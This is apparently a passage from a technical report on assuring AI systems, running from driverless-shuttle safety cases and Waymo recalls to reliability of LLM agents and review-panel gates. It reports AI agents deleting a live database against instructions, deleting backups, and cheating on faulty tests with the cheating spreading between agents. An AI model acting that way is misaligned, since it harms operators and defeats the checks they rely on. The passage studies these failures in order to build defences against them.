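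Other limits are harder to quantify. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Waymo's crashes were mostly on slow streets. Both analyses also rely on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports, because no US rule requires companies to publish how far their cars drive. Some independent transport researchers are still not convinced that driverless cars crash less often than people. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which seems fair for injuries.

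Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare. Teoh and colleagues' data include 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would be in about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. The study found none for Waymo, but a fleet that only matched the human average would also have none about a third of the time.

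Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo could show a clear difference only if its cars had been in no more than one. It does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. Instead, it reports deaths and serious injuries together and calculates a 95% reduction, from the 58 crashes predicted by the benchmark to about three. Even allowing for chance, the reduction is at least about 85%. However, most of these crashes involve serious injuries rather than deaths, so the combined figure could hide a much smaller improvement in deaths.

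Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is relevant, but its strength depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the crashes.

The shuttle's team cannot use any of these results for its own vehicle. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusions to the vehicles they studied. Cruise, whose robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, operated in some of the same cities.

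### What a software update does to the evidence

A failure rate applies to a particular version of the software. Waymo's 271 million miles cover many versions, and the company pools them because splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes for comparison. The pooled figure is a good summary of what the cars have done so far, but it could hide a recent version that is worse than the others. Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether a new version is ready.

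Suppose the shuttle team releases an update every three months and restarts its count of driving hours each time. Each version then drives about 110,000 hours. Even with no failures, the team could claim only that the rate is at most 27 failures per million hours, so it would never come close to demonstrating its target.

Counting all the operating hours from before an update is just as hard to defend. Pan, Hong and Xie treat an update as a repair, after which engineers have to retest whatever it may have affected, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer be valid. Retraining a network could affect almost anything. Even if a simple guard that the update does not touch prevents most accidents, the overall failure rate may change, because the guard's success depends on which mistakes reach it, and retraining changes those.

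Zhao and colleagues take a middle course, in which the assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim in their earlier case. The table shows how much more failure-free driving the new version needs. It also gives the results of the same calculation for the shuttle after its 755,000 hours.

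| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles in Zhao and colleagues' case | Further hours for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | 19 million | 0.2 million (about 6 months) |
| 80% | 170 million | 1.9 million (about 4.4 years) |

In the bottom row, the new version surprisingly needs far more driving than the old one did. The assessor had a 90% belief that the old version met a very strict goal, but has only an 80% belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. The remaining 20% allows for the possibility that the new version is much worse, and driving by the old version cannot remove that doubt.

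The team should therefore focus on showing that an update has not made anything worse. It can run the old and new versions on the same recorded encounters and examine every case in which only the new one fails. It can also make smaller changes, since a corrected map is easier to justify than a retrained detector.

A staged release limits the harm if the comparison misses something. Salako and Muhammad describe schemes in which each period of safe operation by a small fleet justifies a slightly larger one. If the shuttle's team installs an update on five shuttles, those shuttles will drive about 1,800 hours in a month. A fault that causes one failure in every 1,000 hours would have about an 83% chance of showing up in that time. But a rise from one failure per million hours to five would almost certainly go unnoticed.

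## Building the assurance case and keeping it valid in service

By now the shuttle's team has a fault tree, slice tests, some proofs about the braking program and a growing log of driving hours. None of these alone shows that the shuttle is fit to carry passengers. An assurance case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument concerns safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

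*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the emergency brake fails on at most one demand in 1,000". Evidence is a test result, a log or some other record that establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. The case forms a tree, with one main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom.

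A defeater is a reason the argument may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) distinguish two kinds in *Assurance 2.0*. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim or irrelevant to it, as when a team claims good performance in all weather after testing only on dry days. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log showing that the system failed to detect three pedestrians in one week.

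### A short case for the shuttle

The main claim is that, on its mapped route and in its stated conditions, the shuttle fails to brake for a person in its path at most once per million driving hours. The team divides this into claims it can support separately. The figures are the illustrative ones used so far.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle meets at most one person in its path per driving hour | counts from the route | a school opens on the route |
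| The two detectors jointly miss at most 51 people per million encounters | detector tests, plus an estimate that 5% of misses are shared | nobody has measured the 5% |
| The monitor catches 90% of those misses | tests on recorded misses | the monitor learned from the same pictures as the detectors |
| The rest of the shuttle fails on at most 0.3 encounters per million | fault tree and component data | both brakes share a power supply that the tree leaves out |
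| The shuttle stops when it leaves its stated conditions | tests of the range checks | the visibility sensor misses patchy fog |
| The shuttle has no other way of failing to brake | hazard analysis | a hazard that nobody has thought of |

The detectors and the monitor together miss 5.1 people per million encounters, and failures in the rest of the shuttle bring the total to 5.4. At one encounter an hour, the case supports a limit of 5.4 failures per million driving hours. The target is one, so the case fails even if every claim in the table is true.

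The team cannot yet justify adding a row for the laser guard, because nobody has measured how well the guard works. Including it brought the previous section's estimate just within the target, but that estimate assumed that the guard saves 86% of the people whom everything else misses. The 86% came from working backwards from the target, so it is the rate the guard has to achieve.

### The choices left

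The team has to cut the 5.1 misses about sevenfold, to 0.7. The most direct way is to test how well the guard works. As calculated earlier, if the guard saved all 20 people in staged copies of real misses, that would support the 86%, provided the copies resemble the real cases. If the guard does worse, the team could add a heat-sensing camera, which does not depend on visible light, although a parked van would block its view too.

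Narrowing the operational design domain would be quicker. Suppose rain and low sun account for 10% of encounters but 90% of the remaining misses. If the shuttle stops running in those conditions, the misses fall to about 0.57 per million encounters, and the total of 0.87 meets the target. The town would lose roughly a tenth of its service. The team would also need evidence for the 90% figure and a reliable way to detect the start of rain.

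A quieter route would also help, because the target is a rate per hour. With 5.4 failures per million encounters, the same shuttle meets the target on any route where it encounters someone in its path at most once every 5.4 hours. This rules out most town centres but perhaps not a business park.

Credit for lower speed is harder to justify. If a detector can first see a person at 20 metres, the shuttle has 2.5 seconds before it must brake at 5 m/s, and about 9 seconds at 2 m/s. The extra time gives the detectors more pictures, which helps with people they lose for a moment but does little for someone under an umbrella whom neither network recognises in any picture. Slower driving would reduce injuries, because an impact at 2 m/s has only 16% of the energy of one at 5 m/s, but the claim is about failures to brake. The team could instead make a claim about serious injuries, and would then need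 evidence about those.

The team could also ask for a weaker target, which is legitimate if someone outside the team approves it and the case records the change. If the team changes the target on its own after seeing the result, the target is no longer a real test of the system. The best course is probably to start on a quiet route in good conditions and test the guard in the meantime.

### Confirmation bias and the reply of Assurance 2.0

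People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they may read information as supporting what they already believe. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some critics consider this confirmation bias an endemic weakness of such cases. The guard's 86% shows how it could happen without dishonesty. An engineer copies a design goal into the case, and a year later everyone remembers it as an achieved result. Competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but they tend to be involved only occasionally and mostly near the end.

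Bloomfield and Rushby respond by asking for deductive steps wherever possible, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. In many current cases the steps are inductive, meaning that the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. For example, "We have controlled every hazard on our list, so the shuttle is safe" is an inductive step. It becomes deductive only with a side claim that the list is complete, which needs its own evidence.

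The last row of the shuttle's table is a side claim of this kind. Nobody can fully support it on a public road, because the list of hazards is open-ended. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some steps will stay inductive, but want the gap acknowledged and given special attention. For early drafts, they suggest that software tools could insert an unsupported side claim amounting to "something missing here", so that nobody forgets the gap.

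They also want teams to ask whether evidence can tell a claim apart from its opposite. One measure of this, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

$$\frac{t - f}{t + f}$$

where $t$ is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $f$ is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

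Suppose the laser guard stops for all 20 upright mannequins in tests on a dry, open track. A good guard would pass all 20 tests 95% of the time, but one too weak for real streets might still do so 85% of the time, so the measure is only 0.06. If the 20 tests instead recreate real misses, a guard that saves 99% of such people would pass them all 82% of the time, and one that saves 86% or fewer would do so at most 5% of the time. The measure then rises to about 0.89 with the same number of tests.

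Bloomfield and Rushby seldom recommend putting numbers on these chances, and think that rough levels such as "low" and "high" are enough to expose weak evidence. In their own example, testers judge whether results are correct using an oracle that worked well on the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed a little. Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence a value of zero unless the team knows how the changes affect the oracle. The shuttle's team faces the same question about its test labels whenever the route or the detector changes.

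The third part of the reply is to search actively for defeaters and record them much as the team records hazards. For each defeater, the team must either show by closer analysis that the objection fails, or change the system or the case. One way to find defeaters is to write a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. The team might assign two engineers to argue that the shuttle will fail to brake more than once per million hours, and they would probably start with the unmeasured 5%.

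Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief in the main claim justified when the team has dealt with every doubt it has identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Smaller doubts may remain if the team has examined and consciously accepted them. A team can never be certain that it meets this demanding standard, because the file cannot record a doubt that nobody thought of. *Assurance 2.0* is a manifesto that argues for these practices but does not test whether teams that use them find more flaws. The practices are still worth adopting, mainly because a reviewer can challenge a written side claim far more easily than an unstated assumption.

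### Standards for road vehicles

Four documents influence what a reviewer of the shuttle would expect. The table is based on a summary by Salako and Muhammad, who in 2026 still treat the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 as the baseline for production vehicles.

| Document | What it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts | safety requirements, tests of each software unit and of the combined software, control of changes, and reasons to trust tools and reused software |
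| ISO 21448 | functions that are inadequate although nothing has broken | an argument that the risk is not unreasonable, supported by design, testing and work during operation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements in vehicles | safety claims for those elements, using adapted and extended versions of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 |
| ANSI/UL 4600 | self-driving products | a structured examination of the evidence behind the safety claims |

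The four documents complement one another, and the shuttle needs all of them. ISO/PAS 8800, the newest, is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Following all four would make the case easier to review, but a team can complete every required activity and still have a shuttle that misses five people per million encounters.

### Standards for aircraft

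Aviation has further to go, because its software standards call for tracing each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can trace a neural network's parameters like this. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. The committee has published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy. Its main document, ED-324 / ARP6983, will give guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft equipment that uses machine learning.

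Its date has been uncertain. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, while a EUROCAE list of deliverables gave 31 December 2026 and classed the document as a draft. A designer should check its status before relying on it in a certification plan.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its own guidance, a concept paper, in 2024. EASA asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data, the training process and how well the trained model performs on new inputs. The paper covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and EASA has left more autonomous systems for later.

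### The EU AI Act's new dates

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

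The change came through an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The main reasons lawmakers gave were that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Even so, companies should not count on another delay. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the remaining standards appear.

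For the shuttle, the dates matter less than they seem to, because only a few articles of the Act apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, which includes motor vehicles and civil aircraft. The requirements are meant to apply to those products through their own sector's rules. In aviation, for example, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules, as the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains.

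The Act also covers high-risk systems already in use when its duties begin, but only if their design later changes significantly or they are intended for public authorities. This limit is understandable as a transitional rule, but it gives a company a reason to describe a retrained model as a minor update.

### Indicators and drift

A traditional safety case changes little between design changes. Lee and colleagues argue that a safety case for an AI system needs continual updating, with its claims linked to live measurements. For the shuttle, the obvious measurement is the number of people it fails to brake for, but with only two or three such failures a year across the fleet of 100, a doubling would take years to notice.

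A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before accidents happen. For the shuttle, a good one is how often one detector finds a person and the other does not. If each detector misses one person in 1,000 and 5% of the misses are shared, they disagree in 1.9 of every 1,000 encounters. A hundred shuttles that each run 12 hours a day have 8,400 encounters a week, so the team should see about 16 disagreements. If both detectors started missing twice as many people, the team would see about 32 and would notice the change within a week or two.

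Reviewers have to check the recordings, because a disagreement can also mean that one detector raised a false alarm. If each detector raises one false alarm every ten hours, the fleet produces about 1,700 a week. Reviewers would check about a hundred false alarms for every missed person, which is tedious but feasible.

Drift is a gradual change in the conditions or in how well the component copes with them. It can be too slow to show up in any one week, so engineers add up the excess over several weeks. With $x_t$ disagreements in week $t$, a cumulative-sum chart tracks

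$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 20)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds, say, 12. Ordinary weeks with about 16 disagreements keep the sum at or near zero. Three weeks with 24, 25 and 24 take it to 4, 9 and 13, which triggers the alarm, though any one of those weeks could be chance.

This indicator can also mislead. Suppose each detector still misses one person in 1,000, but half of the misses are now shared instead of 5%. Disagreements fall from 16 a week to about 8, which looks like an improvement, but joint misses rise tenfold. The team should treat an unexplained fall in disagreements as an alarm too. People should also review a random sample of recordings in which neither detector reported anyone, and every case in which the laser guard stopped the shuttle.

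All of this depends on good records. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging the software version, the driving conditions and enough sensor data for someone to judge each decision later. They cite a US field trial of connected cars that recorded video alongside vehicle data sampled ten times a second. Analysts later labelled the recordings with the lighting, weather and road layout. With such labels, the shuttle's team could tell whether an alarm comes from one junction, wet evenings or the latest update.

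### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's freeway service in 2026 shows what happens when a repair covers only part of a problem. The record begins with Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | in six events in Phoenix, drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them |
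| 18 May | seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating their software on 16 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | 11 more closed-lane incidents | California barred driverless Waymo cars from its freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |

The service depended on the assumption that a car would recognise a closed lane and stay out of it. NHTSA's document describes two ways this assumption failed in May. The software did not always recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second failure is a conflict between two safety rules, which better detection alone would not resolve.

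Waymo's internal safety committee began its review on 20 April, nine days after the first event and one day after the next five. In May, the committee met the day after the cars entered the closed lanes. The software update improved recognition, gave construction zones more priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and enabled its remote staff to help more. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

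The assumption failed again in the autumn. Three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic the next day, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the DMV's view that the new incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions after May. The ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work.

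On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways while engineers work on a permanent one. This narrows the cars' operational design domain and, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, could change the routes, length and price of rides.

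The public record does not explain why the June update fell short. Most likely, each correction addressed only the incidents before it: ramp signs in April, then cones and priorities in May. In an assurance case, tests against known closures are weak evidence for the claim that the cars handle closures in general. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn's closed-lane incidents, so a crash count would not have revealed the problem. The company's published comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways.

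Other Waymo recalls fit the same pattern to different degrees. In December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 cars that had passed stopped school buses. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, regulators are investigating whether the update issued in that recall failed, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

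The flood recall of May 2026 concerned how Waymo's cars responded after detecting flooding. On faster roads, a car could slow down without stopping for a flooded lane that might be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps on every affected car before it filed the report.

The other recall of 19 November followed a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions at a junction and then briefly stopped detecting the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November. The fault resembles the one in the shuttle's planner, which released the brake when a pedestrian passed behind a parked van. A team that words its hazard list in general terms ("the vehicle stops accounting for a person it can no longer detect") is more likely to find both faults.

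### Changes and triggers for reassessment

An incident review should identify which claim in the case was false. In an incident involving a closed lane, the false claim may be about perception, priorities or the map, and each needs a different repair. The claim that the repair removes the cause, and not only the reported incidents, is new and needs its own evidence and search for defeaters. For Waymo, that would mean testing closures that differ from those of April and May, such as one marked only by police cars.

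The shuttle's team should decide in advance what will trigger a reassessment and what to restrict until it is complete, because after an incident everyone will be under pressure to keep the service running.

| Trigger | Claim to recheck | Restriction until then |
|---|---|---|
| The disagreement chart raises an alarm | the detectors' miss rate | no service in the affected conditions |
| The shuttle fails to brake for someone, even without contact | every claim about detection | no driverless service on similar streets |
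| Roadworks or a new crossing appear on the route | the number of encounters, and the map | no service on that stretch |
| A supplier changes the detector | every claim supported by tests of the old version | the old version stays in use |
| An incident recurs after a repair | the claim that the repair worked | a wider restriction than the first time |

The row about suppliers matters because a team may not control its own components. Lee and colleagues warn that when a system depends on another company's model, that company can change it without notice, and the case then no longer matches the system. The shuttle's team can prevent this by contract and by having the shuttle reject any software version not listed in the case.

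To handle its own updates, the team can label each item of evidence with the version that produced it. If the team retrains one detector, the counts of people on the route and the brake data remain valid, but it has to remeasure the detectors' joint miss rate, the monitor's 90% figure and the laser guard's success rate.

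## Applying the steps to language models and agents

The shuttle's detector does one narrow job, and people agree on what counts as a missed pedestrian. An AI agent's job and failures are harder to define. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly picks an action, carries it out through a software tool and reads the result, until it treats the task as finished. This section's example is an invented agent that maintains a company's cloud service by reading alarms, restarting programs, editing firewall rules and freeing disk space.

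Stating the required service is already difficult. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) observes that it is hard to specify or check for correct behaviour in general-purpose agents, although their failures can have serious consequences. The cloud company can at least write down some outcomes that must never happen, such as deleting the only usable backup or exposing a customer database to the internet.

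The ODD is hard to bound because the agent reads text, and a log file, support ticket or web page can contain almost anything, including instructions that an attacker planted. Pan, Hong and Xie propose that engineers state the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools, the likely drift and the attacks the agent must withstand. It is much easier to limit what the agent can change than what it can read, so a list of permitted machines and operations will usually be the firmest part of the ODD.

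A failure may also lie in the sequence of actions. Suppose the agent silences an alarm to repair a disk, repairs it, and closes the ticket without switching the alarm back on. Every action was permitted and sensible, but the missing step causes the damage. In the four-level framework this is a failure of the operational loop. Pan, Hong and Xie also count a correct result as a failure if the agent reached it through an unauthorised action. An agent that stops and asks for help because it lacks information has behaved reliably.

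### Long tasks

If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. For 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To finish 90% of such tasks without correcting errors, the agent could make only one error in about 950 steps. Correcting errors is an easier way to reach the same rate. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.9% and it finishes about 90% of the tasks.

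The 37% figure also assumes that errors are independent. If all the errors fall in a tenth of the tasks, where each step fails 10% of the time, the average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but 90% of the tasks finish without an error. Concentrating errors in a few tasks helps because every step has to succeed, whereas shared failures did harm with the shuttle's two detectors because one success was enough. The success rate of whole tasks therefore has to be measured directly, since it can't be reliably inferred from the average success rate per step.

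### Average success and success every time

Let $p_i$ be the chance that an agent completes task $i$. Three different averages over the tasks are in common use:

| Measure | Usual name | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| success on a single attempt | pass@1 | $E[p]$ |
| at least one success in $k$ attempts | pass@k | $1 - E[(1-p)^k]$ |
| success on all $k$ attempts | pass^k | $E[p^k]$ |

Two agents can both average 50% but differ in how consistently they succeed. One always completes the same half of the tasks and never the others, so its chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts at a randomly chosen task is also 50%. The other has an even chance on every attempt at every task, so its chance of 20 successes is about one in a million. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits work where somebody can check the attempts and keep the best one. Pass^k, the chance that all k succeed,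 is the relevant measure for a cloud agent that changes live systems, because nobody can choose among its attempts.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or giving an employee access to a program. They gave each of 18 models 20 attempts at each task. After every attempt, automatic checks compared the final state of the databases with the required state, and any wrong, missing or extra change counted as a failure.

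Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4% but completed 17.6% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time.

Claude Opus 5 must be dependable on some tasks and poor on others. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row, since $0.665^{20}$ is about 0.0003. Outside the 47.5% of tasks it completed every time, its average success rate is about 36%. Qwen3.8-27B had mixed results on 78% of the tasks, and succeeded on those about half the time. A company could use Claude Opus 5 by narrowing the ODD to the tasks the model handles well, if the company can recognise those tasks beforehand. Narrowing the ODD in the same way would leave very few tasks for Qwen3.8-27B.

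Even 20 successes in a row are weak evidence by the standards of dependability engineering, because an agent that fails one time in seven would do this nearly 5% of the time. Many of the failed attempts also ended cleanly after valid actions, with no error message. These are content failures without a signal, like missing the person under the umbrella.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether models become more reliable as they become more capable. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of each instruction, and injected tool faults with a probability of 20%. Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but an overall score for consistency, robustness and well-judged confidence rose only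 slightly.

Oddly, most models still performed well when tools broke, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The customer-service set is small because 24 of its original 50 tasks contained errors, and Rabanser and colleagues tested the models with only one supporting program on each benchmark. Newer models have come out since both studies, so the percentages will soon be out of date, though the gap between average and repeated success will probably last longer.

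### An agent that manages a cloud service

Rabanser and colleagues report that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Instructions influence a language model but don't guarantee that it will comply, so the cloud company needs limits that hold even when the agent ignores them.

The first limit is on permissions. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the agent cannot change anything itself. It submits a proposal that names the resource, the operation and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a separate program, the execution gate, decides whether to carry it out. Pan, Hong and Xie similarly advise giving an agent no more authority than an untrusted account. They also advise checking every important action against the original authorisation when one agent delegates work to another,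 because permissions can become less precise as agents summarise them for each other.

The next step is to make actions reversible. Instead of deleting old files, the gate can move them to a holding area for 30 days. It can save the current firewall settings before every change and restore them automatically unless a test of the service passes within ten minutes. Reversing a change doesn't always undo its harm, though. If a firewall change exposes a database for those ten minutes, an attacker may copy the data before the gate restores the settings.

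Rule-based checks before execution catch many of the remaining dangers. A rule can block any deletion of a storage volume that has no backup, or any change that opens an administrative port to the internet. Rules work poorly when the danger depends on context. In an example from He and Yu, an agent must free disk space and finds a directory called "active" among the backups. It takes the name to mean backups still in progress and, using a valid command that it has permission to issue, deletes the only restore points for the live database.

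The last element is a simpler system that takes over. In the 2024 slides, Huang describes such a design from the network-equipment maker Huawei. A learned system manages a network from end to end, with no hand-written procedures for analysing performance figures or locating faults, while a rule-based system is kept only to guard a "red line" and prevent the worst outcomes. This is close to the Simplex architecture. Huang calls it "still controversial", but adds that it suits both the system engineers, who want the simplest way to build a function, and the reliability engineers, who want a safeguard. Huang reports no test of the design and leaves open how to collect the training data, how to make the learned system generalise and how to recognise a harmful action. Huang expects all three to require a good network simulator.

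For the cloud service, the fallback could restart failed programs, restore the last working configuration and call an engineer. As with the shuttle's brakes, the system has to switch to the fallback while it can still recover. A script can restore yesterday's firewall settings but not a deleted backup, so the guard has to stop irreversible actions before they run. Freezing all changes is safe when the service is running normally, but not during an outage, when something has to keep repairing it.

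### Approval by a panel of models

He and Yu's main proposal is to have a panel of two, four or seven language models review each change for dangers that fixed rules miss, with more reviewers for riskier changes. The reviewers come from different model families and play different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. They can read the relevant data but can't change anything, and reviewers in critical roles can veto a change. The gate verifies the signed votes before it acts.

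He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 scenarios, which they generated from templates and labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They used 100 scenarios for calibration and based the main results on 250 safe and 120 unsafe scenarios from the remaining 400, running each five times.

| Who approves the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
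| the proposing agent, reviewing itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| a panel of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| a panel of different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The diverse panel typically took 1.5 to 4 seconds, depending on the risk. To see what the rates would mean, suppose the cloud agent proposes 200 changes a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, which makes 73 harmful changes a year. Fixed rules would let about 25 through. If nine in ten of those are reversible, two or three a year would still do permanent damage. The diverse panel would let through one harmful change every four or five years, but also block about six harmless changes a day.

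The 0.3% is uncertain because it comes from 120 distinct unsafe scenarios, and even a panel that made no mistakes on 120 independent cases could have a true error rate of up to 2.5%. The comparison with the one-model panel is also uneven. All of that panel's reviewers used a small, fast model, while the diverse panel could include two reviewers that used the strongest kind, so some of the gain may come from better reviewers rather than diversity. He and Yu also note that templates may leave out rare interactions between services.

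In a simulation where the reviewers' errors were fully correlated, the diverse panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes, or about six a year in the example.

### Whether several models make a sound vote

Some designers would go further and have models vote, as the computers in an aircraft do. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running $3f+1$ AI models so that the majority can override up to $f$ faulty ones. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. The mathematics is sound but doesn't establish how many models will fail on the same input, which is the quantity in doubt. In one of the paper's examples, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. The calculations for the shuttle led to the opposite rule, that any one detector should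 be able to brake.

Language models often make the same mistakes as one another, as programs did in the repeated Knight-Leveson experiment. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes could not identify which one.

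Language models that companies use to grade other models' work show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a whole panel of such judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges would. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one, so buying from several providers is unlikely to solve the problem. Mixing leading commercial models with openly available ones worked best among the combinations tested. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

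There is less evidence on confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT and Claude models on 46 hard questions. The models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, but the sample was too small for a statistically significant result.

A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains why extra voters soon stop helping. If each of $N$ models is right with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between any two, the share of models that are right has variance

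$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big)$$

Independent models would have a variance of $p(1-p)/M$, so $N$ correlated models are worth

$$M = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, nine models are worth three, and no number of them is worth more than four. The ceiling of $1/\rho$ resembles the limit of $1/\beta$ on what redundancy could do for the shuttle's detectors.

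A panel is still useful if a single well-founded objection can stop a change. When He and Yu removed the vetoes from their panel, unsafe approvals rose from 0.3% to 3.7%, while rejections of safe changes fell only from 3.1% to 2.6%. For an action that nobody can undo, preventing those unsafe approvals is worth rejecting a few more safe changes. The company should measure how often its reviewers approve the same bad change. Until it has, it should treat agreement between them as modest evidence.

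### Cheating that spreads between agents

The correlations so far come from what models share before they start work. Agents that read each other's work can also acquire a common fault while they run. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Its instructions were to report any task it could not complete and not to write code to satisfy particular tests. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

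When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' programs, each marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a cheating program marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label made copying more common, but agents still copied cheats without it. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents get both permission to cheat and a working method from the record, and the method would explain why a rejected cheat still spreads.

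Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that was already marked as accepted in the record.

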